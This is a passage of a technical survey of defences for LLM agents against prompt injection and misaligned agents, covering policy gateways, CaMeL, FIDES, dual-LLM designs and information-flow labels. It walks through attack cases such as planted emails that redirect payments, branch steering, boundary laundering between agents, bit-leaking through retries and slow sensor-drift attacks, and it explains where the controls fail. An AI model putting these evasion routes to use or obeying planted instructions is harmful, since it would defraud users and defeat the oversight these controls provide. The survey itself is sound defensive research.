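The guarantee is that the set of permitted calls never grows without approval. But the model that drafts the new policy now reads text that an attacker may have written. One of the recent messages in the example contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and a model that followed it could add permission to send that email. *Progent*'s solver would detect that the policy had grown. It could not determine whether the user's task or the attacker caused the change, because both requests arrive in tool results, so whoever approves the update would have to judge.

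*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns of this weakness, in which hostile tool results may lead the update step to relax the rules. *Trident* avoids it by never showing tool results to the model that writes the policy, but it sends the user more requests when a task turns out to need something unexpected.

In the main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, which removes the guarantee. Attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time, less often than with the first policy alone, because updates also remove permissions that the task no longer needs. Human review reduced the success rate to zero, and only 6% of updates required approval. The standard AgentDojo attacks target the agent and not the model that writes its policy, so these figures are weak evidence of how Progent handles an attacker who targets the updates.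 Shi and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack and report that Progent still reduced its success substantially.

### A gateway against disguised commands

Jing tested a gateway under harsher assumptions. The agent runs commands on a Windows computer and is itself the adversary, either because an attacker has taken it over or because it has bad aims of its own. The design follows separation of duties, the accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive action. A planner proposes actions, a gate checks them against 17 fixed rules, an executor carries out those approved, and an auditor reviews the log.

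The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 dangerous actions in disguise, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 tests with a broken part, such as a missing policy file. The main measure covers the 117 disguised actions that could run. When the gate returned "ask", Jing counted the action as executed, on the pessimistic assumption that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request.

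| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gateway | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gateway | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gateway and operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The full gateway let through 36 of the 117 attacks, and the sandbox stopped 27 of those. Many of them used an alternative name for a protected file or reached it through a link. A text rule can miss these, but the operating system has to work out which file the command refers to. The sandbox also refused some ordinary work, which Jing attributes to the gateway permitting work in folders where the sandbox did not allow writing.

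The 7.7% is partly a prediction, because Jing modelled how the sandbox would treat each case. A later run of 94 attacks against the real sandbox gave 66 usable results, and five of those attacks (7.6%) had an effect. The rates are close, but these were not the five attacks that the model had predicted. One deleted a file outside the agent's workspace, because the sandbox restricted deletions on only one of the computer's disk volumes. The large drop from 98.3% is better supported than the exact final figure.

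Running the attacks also exposed four bugs that design review had missed. In one, the gate approved a description of an action without checking the file that would run, so a change to the file after approval went unnoticed. When Jing had the executor compare the file's exact contents with the approved version, the share of tampering attempts that failed rose from 61.3% to 90.3%.

For comparison, Jing tested three models without a gateway on a sample of the same cases, instructing them to seek approval before any dangerous action. Disguised attacks succeeded against them in 89.8% to 100% of cases. These figures again count a request for approval as an execution, so they overstate the harm that would occur with an attentive person present. The models' inconsistency is more telling. They gave the same answer in all five repetitions of a case only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, whereas the gate's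 fixed rules always give the same answer for the same action and policy state.

### When refusals help the agent succeed

Refusing calls usually means that an agent completes less work, but Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a setting where it completed more. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The airline's tools don't enforce that policy. If the agent cancels a booking against the rules, the tool cancels it and reports no error. With GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

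The team placed four small checks in front of the tools. Each reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. They block ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent has not read.

Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave nearly the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team did not repeat that test. The rejected call would have ruined the final state of the database, and after a rejection the agent had a chance to find a permitted solution. Part of the gain may come from the explanation the agent received rather than from the block itself, and the team did not separate the two effects.

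Most of the benefit came from the cancellation check, which fired 161 times in the team's audit and was right every time. The baggage check fired 42 times and was right twice. It was deterministic, so it kept repeating the same mistake. On retail tasks, where the tools already enforce the policy, similar checks brought no gain, and a bug in them blocked some valid calls.

The cancellation check also worked when the user lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the check handled this correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without it, because the check used the booking record instead of the customer's claims.

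Two features limit what these results imply for containment. First, the checks fail open, so a call goes through if its check crashes. That suits a study of reliability but violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Second, the method works only for rules that code can decide from the call and the database. It can enforce "cancel only if the fare is refundable" but not "cancel only if the customer has a good reason", which needs judgement.

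### Checking a value against physics

The airline cases could be decided from the database because its records were correct. In a factory, the agent relies on sensor readings, which an attacker may have altered. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) built a gateway for agents that schedule machine maintenance. A prediction program reads the sensors and estimates how many cycles of use a machine has left. The agent combines the estimate with text from manuals and issues a work order. An attacker can also plant text in a manual.

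ConfGuard checks whether an estimate of a machine's remaining life is physically possible. Remaining life cannot rise without repair, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. If a new estimate differs too much from the machine's recent history, ConfGuard sends the case to a person.

ConfGuard's second check compares the agent's decision with a fixed rule that derives the right level of urgency from the estimate and its margin of error. In one example, the estimate is 70 cycles with a range from about 42 to 98, for which the rule prescribes an inspection. A planted service bulletin causes the agent to order immediate maintenance instead, though it still reports the 70 cycles accurately. A check on the number alone would find nothing wrong, but ConfGuard rejects the order because it doesn't match the rule.

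Arunkumar and colleagues tested these checks on simulated jet-engine data with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the agent. They compared them with a Progent-style monitor, which controls the agent's tools and tracks whether a value came from retrieved text. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Planted text changes the urgency | Planted text changes another field | Altered sensor readings |
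|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model only | 29% | 18% | 54% |
| Monitor of tools and origins | 29% | 0% | 54% |
| ConfGuard's decision check alone | 0% | 18% | 88% |
| ConfGuard, both checks | 0% | 16% | 12% |
| ConfGuard and the monitor of origins | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The origin monitor caught false part numbers because they came from a retrieved document, but it missed a false sensor estimate because that came from the proper source. ConfGuard caught false sensor estimates but missed false part numbers, so the two work best together. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that ConfGuard's zero attack success rate for urgency follows from the design, because an attack counts as successful only if it produces the mismatch that the check rejects. The full system sent 8% of decisions to a person when there was no attack.

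The 88% result arose because the premise that inputs are true did not hold. When the sensor readings were false, the decision check derived the wrong urgency from them and enforced it. Without the check, the agent sometimes chose a harmless inspection, but the check rejected that choice and made the agent act on the false estimate.

The physical check has a related weakness, because it relies on a history that the attacker can influence. In another test, an idealised attacker shifted the readings slowly enough for each estimate to pass. Each accepted estimate became part of the history used to check the next, and the attacker eventually produced false alarms on 63.8% of readings from healthy machines. Stricter thresholds slowed the attacker, but Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that only a reference the attacker cannot influence would stop it.

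## Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A gateway checks the calls an agent proposes, but it often cannot determine whether the user's request or a stranger's email led to them. Another approach is to keep the email away from the model that chooses the actions. Several designs do this by splitting the agent's work between two models, with ordinary software between them.

### The dual-LLM pattern

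Willison proposed a design of this kind, the dual-LLM pattern, in April 2023. It has three parts:

- The planner, which Willison calls the privileged LLM, takes the user's request and chooses the actions. It never reads text from untrusted sources.
- The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The design assumes that it could "go rogue at any moment".
- The controller is ordinary software. It carries out the planner's actions, stores the results and passes text to the quarantined model.

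The controller gives each result a name, and the planner uses the name without seeing the content. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the caterer's invoice in the email that Jane forwarded, and then to let Jane know:

1. The planner asks for Jane's email. The controller fetches it, stores it as EMAIL and tells the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks for the account number and the amount in EMAIL. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores its answers as ACCOUNT and AMOUNT.
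3. The planner requests a payment of AMOUNT to ACCOUNT. The controller replaces the names with the stored values and makes the payment.
4. The planner requests a message telling Jane that the caterer has the money.

The planted request for the attendee list now has no effect, because the planner never receives it and the quarantined model cannot send anything. The planted change of bank details still works. The quarantined model reports the new account number, and the controller pays the attacker. This happens even when the model works correctly, since the email gives that number as the one to use.

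Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledges this flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers had pointed out. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. Anyone who can plant text in the notes can redirect the document.

Willison had already listed other weaknesses. The design treats everything the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text exposes the planner to it. The quarantined model's summary could persuade the user to copy private data into a website. A single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner would also defeat the design. Willison allows the planner to receive the quarantined model's answer in only one case, when the answer must come from a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that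 it does.

### A program written before any data arrives

The DeepMind researchers' own design, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the planner do all its work at the start. The planner writes a complete program before the agent reads any data. For the caterer's invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_email(sender="Jane")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email)
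pay(source="team account", to=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
send_email(to="Jane", body="The caterer has been paid.")
```

An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program line by line. According to Willison, the program is written in a restricted version of Python because language models already write Python well. The program also specifies the form each of the quarantined model's answers must take, such as an email address.

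Because the interpreter carries out every step, it can record where each value came from. Here the account number came from the email, so a rule could block the payment or require the user's approval. This closes the gap in the dual-LLM pattern, but only if someone has written the rule.

The division of work can also protect privacy. Extracting a number from an email is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the planner then sees the request but not the emails.

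*SPA* (2026) describes a later design that also checks a plan before a deterministic interpreter follows it exactly. The design can run each tool in a temporary container with no network access, a read-only file system and a time limit. The container adds some of the isolation that the coverage premise requires, which a plan alone does not provide.

The interpreter belongs to the trusted computing base, so its mistakes matter. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that no one has proved that CaMeL enforces its rules soundly, and they describe two ways it can leak data. One arises because the code around the interpreter retries failed runs. Whether a rule blocked a run can reveal one bit of secret data, and repeated runs can reveal the rest.

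### What control-flow integrity guarantees

The main protection from planning in advance is control-flow integrity. In systems security, this means a program can follow only the paths that a policy permits. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapts the term to agents. An agent has control-flow integrity if its execution stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

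The planner computes a plan from only the request and the trusted descriptions. The plan contains one or more possible sequences of tool calls. When it runs, untrusted data can affect which sequence occurs and what values the calls carry, but it cannot add a new sequence. The plan for the invoice has no branches, so it contains only one sequence. Whatever the email contains, the agent can only fetch one message, make one payment and write to Jane, in that order.

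The guarantee does not cover the values, so the payment can still go to the wrong account. It also doesn't limit the number of calls if the plan contains a loop over untrusted data. For example, a program that pays every invoice in an email would also pay any that an attacker added.

The guarantee also protects less when the tools are less specific. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that commits in advance to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Planted text could still influence the commands' arguments so that the assistant finds sensitive files and moves them to a public network drive.

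Control-flow integrity, like any protection that only isolates the planner, does not constrain a misaligned planner. But because the plan is written in advance, a person or another program can inspect all of it before anything happens. Inspection is easy when the plan is four lines of code, but much harder for the longer plans that some tasks need.

### Planning one step at a time

A planner can also stay isolated without writing the whole program first. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the planner proposes one call, receives the result and then proposes the next. If a result is less trusted or more secret than what the planner has already read, FIDES replaces it with a variable name. The planner can read all other results directly and respond to them.

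Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of calls and the same final response would complete it whatever the data contained. For example, an agent can send the user's three latest emails to a colleague because the planner can pass them on by name. If the user wants a summary instead, the quarantined model can write it without changing the plan. A task is data-dependent if different data would require different calls or a different response. For example, an agent that has to complete today's items in a to-do app cannot choose its tools until it has read them.

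For data-dependent tasks, the FIDES planner can open a variable and read its content, but FIDES then treats the planner's later choices as influenced by that content, and its rules may block some actions. The planner can instead ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction.

CaMeL can use such an answer without showing it to the planner. Its program can include a line such as "if the email contains an invoice, pay it", and the interpreter checks the condition. A planner that works step by step has to see the answer before it can choose the next call, which gives untrusted data a small influence over the planner.

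Hiding text from the planner was not enough on its own in Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo. Without rules on tool calls, every planner they tested, including FIDES, was vulnerable to practical attacks. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark.

### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

Some agents operate a computer by looking at a screenshot, clicking or typing, and looking again. A web page can display anything, so keeping untrusted text from the planner means the planner cannot see the screen at all. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting. The planner writes a full program without seeing the screen, and a quarantined vision model reports what is on the screen while the program runs.

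Their planning method, NOVA, structures the program around a repeated routine. The program first asks for a description of the screen. It then has a quarantined model check a prediction against that description, for example that a cookie banner is visible. Finally, the interpreter uses the verdict to select one of the branches the planner wrote in advance. The planner has to foresee every situation that might arise, so the programs become long, as these averages show:

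| Per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Computer tasks, basic version | Computer tasks, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

Roughly half of a NOVA plan is fallbacks that go unused in any given run, but they are still worth including. On 60 tasks that UI-TARS, a small model, could do without isolation, the basic version succeeded on 11 within three attempts and NOVA on 35.

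Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Without isolation and limited to 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks in one attempt each. The isolated version solved 62 of those (57%) within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. The higher figure applies only if someone can pick out the successful attempt, and on a real computer the failed ones might leave unwanted changes behind.

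But the 28% is probably too pessimistic, because the team chose tasks that Claude had just solved, and Claude might not have solved all of them again.

The paper also reports that smaller models improve by up to 19%, but this figure compares three attempts with isolation to one attempt without it. UI-TARS alone solved 60 of 339 tasks, while the isolated version solved 51 on its first attempt and 77 within three.

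The choice of planner affected results more than the choice of screen-reading model. The design solved between 65% and 68% of the 60 tasks within five attempts with each of three screen-reading models. When the planner was varied on a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the weakest planners solved four. All of these models date from 2025, so stronger planners may already lose less performance under this design.

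The team also built a version on FIDES. It solved about as many of the 60 tasks within five attempts (67%, compared with 65% for the CaMeL version), but fewer on the first attempt (33%, compared with 42%). It used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for the CaMeL version, because the planner processed the whole history again at every step. In the FIDES version, the planner also had to see the quarantined model's verdicts to choose between courses of action. Enough queries could reveal everything on the screen, so the team limited how often the planner could query the same hidden value.

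Rules about values are hard to apply here. A call to a payment tool includes the recipient, but a click includes only a screen position, and the same click could log in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested the design without such rules. An attacker cannot add an action to the plan, but about 24 of the 40 branches in an average plan depend on a quarantined model's output. This allows branch steering, in which an attacker deceives the agent into taking a harmful path that its plan already contains.

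### When agents instruct other agents

Large tasks often involve several agents, with an orchestrator that delegates work to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether protecting each agent with CaMeL protects the whole system, and found that it does not.

In one example, a user asks the orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The orchestrator uses one agent to read the database and another to send messages. The database contains a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator plan using only a name for this text, not its contents, so their plans do not change. But the orchestrator's program inserts the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the request as coming from a trusted user, so its planner reads the instruction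 and writes a program that also sends the email.

Each agent kept to its own plan, but the system as a whole lost control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that if agents can include earlier results in their requests, any hierarchy of two or more agents with a source of untrusted text violates control-flow integrity for some user request.

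Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and any values that came from tools, which are passed separately under names. The interpreter refuses a request if its instruction depends on any tool's output.

The team divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for GPT-4.1. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering. The attackers' goals came from the original single-agent benchmark, so the 0.2% is weak evidence of how well separate CaMeL agents would resist an attacker who deliberately targets the boundaries.

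The team measured the loss in performance on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Using CaMeL separately in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. In several cases, a specialist could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the orchestrator's program continued as usual.

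Multi-CaMeL works only if the interpreter detects every instruction that depends on a tool's output. Garby and colleagues showed that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such a dependence when untrusted data causes the program to skip a step that would have changed a value. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their software inherits this flaw. Their security argument therefore holds for the design but not fully for the current code, which violates the correctness premise.

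### Six patterns for restricting an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL among six patterns that follow the same principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

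| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
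| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted results only by name | Corrupt those results |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program before any data arrives | Corrupt values and influence which branch runs |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the first step, such as a database query |

CaMeL, the computer-use design and multi-CaMeL use code-then-execute, while FIDES is closer to the dual-LLM pattern. Context minimisation instead addresses attacks in the user's own message, such as a customer's attempt to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount.

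Simpler patterns are often enough. Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file sent to accounts, but could also have done that by writing a fake invoice.

Restricted answers still need care. For a coding agent that needs outside documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model reduce the text to a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title as their paper, doubts that this is safe, because even a short name could carry a harmful suggestion.

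Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little by planning in advance, because untrusted data should very rarely determine which actions it takes. The original caterer request in *Trident* is an exception, because the agent has to follow whatever instructions are in the email, and a planner that cannot read them cannot plan the actions. Fixing the plan in advance blocks both of the lines the attacker planted, but it also prevents the agent from finishing the job.

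## Tracking where data came from

Even with planning in advance, the caterer's payment could still go to a false account number. Information-flow control addresses this by giving every value a label that records how trusted and how secret it is. The proxy works out labels for new values as the program computes them, and checks the labels before each tool call.

### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label records whether an untrusted party could have influenced a value. In the simplest scheme, it is either "trusted" or "untrusted". A confidentiality label records who may learn the value. It can be "public" or "secret", or a list of permitted readers.

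When a program computes a value from others, the result is no more trusted, and no less secret, than any of its inputs. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and one secret input makes it secret. With lists of readers, only people on every input's list may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text that combines them. In symbols, if z comes from x and y, then

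label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔, the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Researchers call a set of labels ordered in this way a lattice.

The rule also covers the quarantined model. The proxy cannot determine which parts of a prompt influenced the model's answer, so the answer gets the combined label of everything in the prompt.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in the email that Jane forwarded, and that only the user and Jane may read the attendee list. The values then have these labels:

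| Value | Comes from | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account to pay from | User's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Email text | Caterer or attacker | Untrusted | User, Jane, caterer |
| Account number to pay | Email text | Untrusted | User, Jane, caterer |
| Amount | Email text | Untrusted | User, Jane, caterer |
| Attendee list | Company file | Trusted | User, Jane |
| Note giving the amount and the attendees | Amount and attendee list | Untrusted | User, Jane |

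Suppose the payment policy requires both accounts to be trusted but accepts an untrusted amount of up to $5,000. When the program calls the payment tool, the proxy refuses the payment because the recipient's account number is untrusted, even though the first account is trusted and the amount is under the cap. A call that sent the attendee list to the attacker's address would fail on secrecy, because the attacker is not a permitted reader. The note in the last row could not go to the caterer either, although the caterer may read the invoice.

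The proxy would also refuse to pay an honest caterer this way, because a label records where a number came from, not whether it is correct. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) makes this criticism of several label-based designs. The program can avoid the refusal by taking the account number from the company's vendor record, but it must look up the caterer using a name from the user's request. If the name came from the email, the combining rule would make the result untrusted, because an attacker could have chosen which vendor to look up.

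The labels are themselves facts on which the proxy decides, so the containment argument's premise of true inputs now covers them too.

### CaMeL's tags and classical capabilities

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design in which the planner writes a whole program in advance, calls its labels capabilities. Willison describes them as "effectively tags" on variables. They don't give access to anything, unlike capabilities in the usual computer security sense, such as Hardy's, which are tokens that give their holder access to an object.

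According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, each tag records a value's sources and permitted readers. Each tool's policy is a short Python function. When the program calls the tool, the interpreter passes this function the call, its arguments and their tags, and the function returns "allow" or "deny". The tags help with the confused deputy problem because they record which party supplied a value, such as an account number.

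*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses capabilities in a sense closer to Hardy's. Its system, TACIT, tracks what code can do instead of where data came from. For example, a function that processes classified data cannot print, write files or contact a server. The Scala compiler checks this before the agent's code runs, while CaMeL checks its tags during the run.

### FIDES: labelling the planner's conversation

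FIDES, the Microsoft design that plans one step at a time, labels the planner's conversation as well as the data. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of every message in it, and each call the planner proposes inherits that label. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- A call with consequences goes ahead only if the conversation and the call's arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data out goes ahead only if every recipient may read the data.

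The second policy does not stop an injected instruction from triggering a call, but it limits what the call can disclose.

The first policy soon blocks a planner that reads every result directly. One untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the proxy then refuses every consequential call for the rest of the task. Enforcing the policies reduced the completion rate of such a planner, using GPT-4o, from 98.8% to 37.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

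This is why FIDES hides such results behind variable names. It can label the fields of a result separately, so the planner might see when an email arrived but not what it says. The decision to make a call and its arguments also have separate labels, so a policy can require that the decision to send a message and the recipient be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the body.

Sometimes the planner has to learn something about hidden text. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

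1. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting, and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
2. The planner reads the answer.
3. If it is "yes", the planner asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants. FIDES stores them in a variable that the planner does not open.
4. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable.

The answer in step 1 is untrusted, but FIDES adds the answer's type to its label. A policy can then accept an untrusted "yes" or "no" where it would refuse an untrusted sentence, because an answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits. The attacker can still put a false meeting in the calendar, because the details come from the email. Costa and colleagues did not enforce answer formats in their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show whether this part of the design works.

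Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers, in May 2026 (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

### Planning to need fewer approvals

When a call fails a check, the proxy can request human approval instead of refusing the call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES designed to need fewer of these approvals. FIDES does not give its planner the policies, so the planner may open an untrusted email unnecessarily and then need approval for every consequential step that follows. Prudentia gives the planner the label of its conversation and the policy of each tool. Before opening a hidden variable, the planner must explain why this is necessary and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

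The planner can also ask the user to endorse a variable, which relabels its contents as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential call, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the user then vouches for every line of the email, including any they overlooked. In the caterer case, a user who endorsed Jane's email after skimming it would approve the attacker's bank details.

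Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent option for secrets because whether an agent should release private data depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to ask the user about each call.

They compared four agents on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini as the model:

| Agent | Approvals needed, all tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
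| Labels, nothing hidden | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The difference in approvals was larger with o4-mini: 19.2 for Prudentia and 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall in that test, 73.2% compared with 75.7% for FIDES.

The approval counts cover only completed tasks with no attack, and assume the user grants every request. They measure how often the agent interrupts users, not how well users decide. Fewer requests may lead users to read each one more carefully, but Kolluri and colleagues did not test this.

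Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites. Without a defence, between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted the agent, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia stopped them all and needed no approvals. However, the users' tasks were easy to protect because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which required reading untrusted text.

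### Explicit and implicit flows

In an explicit flow, data moves directly from one value to another, as when the account number in the email becomes the recipient of a payment. In an implicit flow, data influences a decision, and the outcome can reveal something about the data. Suppose a program reads the attendee list and, if anyone has a nut allergy, sends the caterer a fixed message asking for a nut-free menu. The message contains nothing copied from the list, but sending it reveals that someone has an allergy. Untrusted data can also flow implicitly, for example by determining whether a payment happens.

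*SPA* tracks implicit flows by keeping a label for the part of the program that is running. Every step inside a branch or loop inherits the label of the condition that led to it. The message to the caterer then counts as secret, so the proxy blocks it.

FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which means that, for any given sequence of steps, changing the secret data does not change what reaches public places. The choice of sequence can still depend on a secret. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking such implicit flows would prevent an agent from doing almost anything public after it had read a secret.

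The stronger property is noninterference, which is defined in terms of an observer who can see only values up to a certain label. A program satisfies noninterference if this observer sees the same results from any two starting states that differ only in values the observer cannot see. For secrecy, this means that changing secret inputs never changes public outputs, and for integrity, that changing untrusted inputs never changes trusted outputs.

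Since no monitor of a single run can test this directly, label systems enforce a stricter condition that guarantees it.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Tracking implicit flows is easy to get wrong, as CaMeL's interpreter shows. Suppose a program records that a customer is rich, then corrects the record only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the record as secret when the correction runs. If the balance is high, the correction never runs, so the record stays public and reveals that the balance is high.

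*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents that prevents such errors. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. If the model replies with code, the code runs under the conversation's label. The interpreter stops a program if a decision based on a secret would alter a conversation with a less secret label. A program can open a separate conversation to read untrusted text, so developers can build a quarantined model in the language without making it a fixed part of every agent.

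Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the result. The theorem differs from the simple definition in two ways:

- Models choose their words partly at random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of results and not single results.
- A secret may affect whether the program finishes.

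If both runs are certain to finish, the observer sees each result with the same probability in both. Otherwise, the statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most the average of the two runs' chances of not finishing. If one run fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, the distance is at most 3%. Repeated runs can increase this leak, as they do in CaMeL.

Under the theorem, even a fully compromised planner can do only what the tools' checks permit, as long as the program relabels nothing. But the tools' developer has to label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive action. The planner's own words also count as trusted if its conversation contains only trusted text, so a misaligned planner could invent an account number that would be labeled trusted. The integrity labels protect against a deceived agent, while the remaining limits on a misaligned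 one come from the secrecy labels and the rest of the policy.

To test the language, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Two-thirds of the attacks tested the labels only weakly, because they needed a tool call that the user's task would never include. Both successful attacks were on a task where the user asks the agent to make whatever payment is described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and Randori's planner had relabelled those contents as trusted.

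### Label creep

The combining rule can make labels more restrictive but never less. As a task continues, more values are labeled untrusted or secret, so the proxy blocks more calls. This effect, called label creep, can make a secure agent much less useful. In Garby and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 banking runs without its policies and only 18 with them.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents passing data to each other, without using language models, to find out how much improving the design could help. Once an agent had handled sensitive data, all its later calls counted as sensitive. The researchers used the share of sensitive calls as a stand-in for lost work.

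Direct connections between agents reduced label creep, because data no longer passed through intermediaries and made them sensitive too. In tasks of 20 calls, four of which introduced sensitive data, routing everything through one central agent raised the share of sensitive calls by about five percentage points compared with the ideal layout. Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them.

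But more direct connections mean more channels to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Even the ideal layout did not prevent label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relabel data.

Another approach ignores inputs that did not affect the model's answer. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates which inputs a model used by examining its attention, the internal weights that control how much each word draws on earlier ones. When set to miss about 1% of real influences, the tool removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, no attack passed the integrity check.

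The possible gain is limited, though. In the open-source programs that Xu and colleagues studied, only 12% to 14% of inputs had no effect on the output, so most labels were justified. The 1% is also an average, and it holds only if new cases resemble those used to set up the tool. An attacker can write text unlike those cases, so a proxy that relies on these estimates no longer gives a deterministic guarantee.

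### Relabelling data as safe

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two ways to relax a label. Declassification permits a specified release of secret data, and endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. Both are exceptions to noninterference, so the guarantee depends on who may make them and on what grounds.

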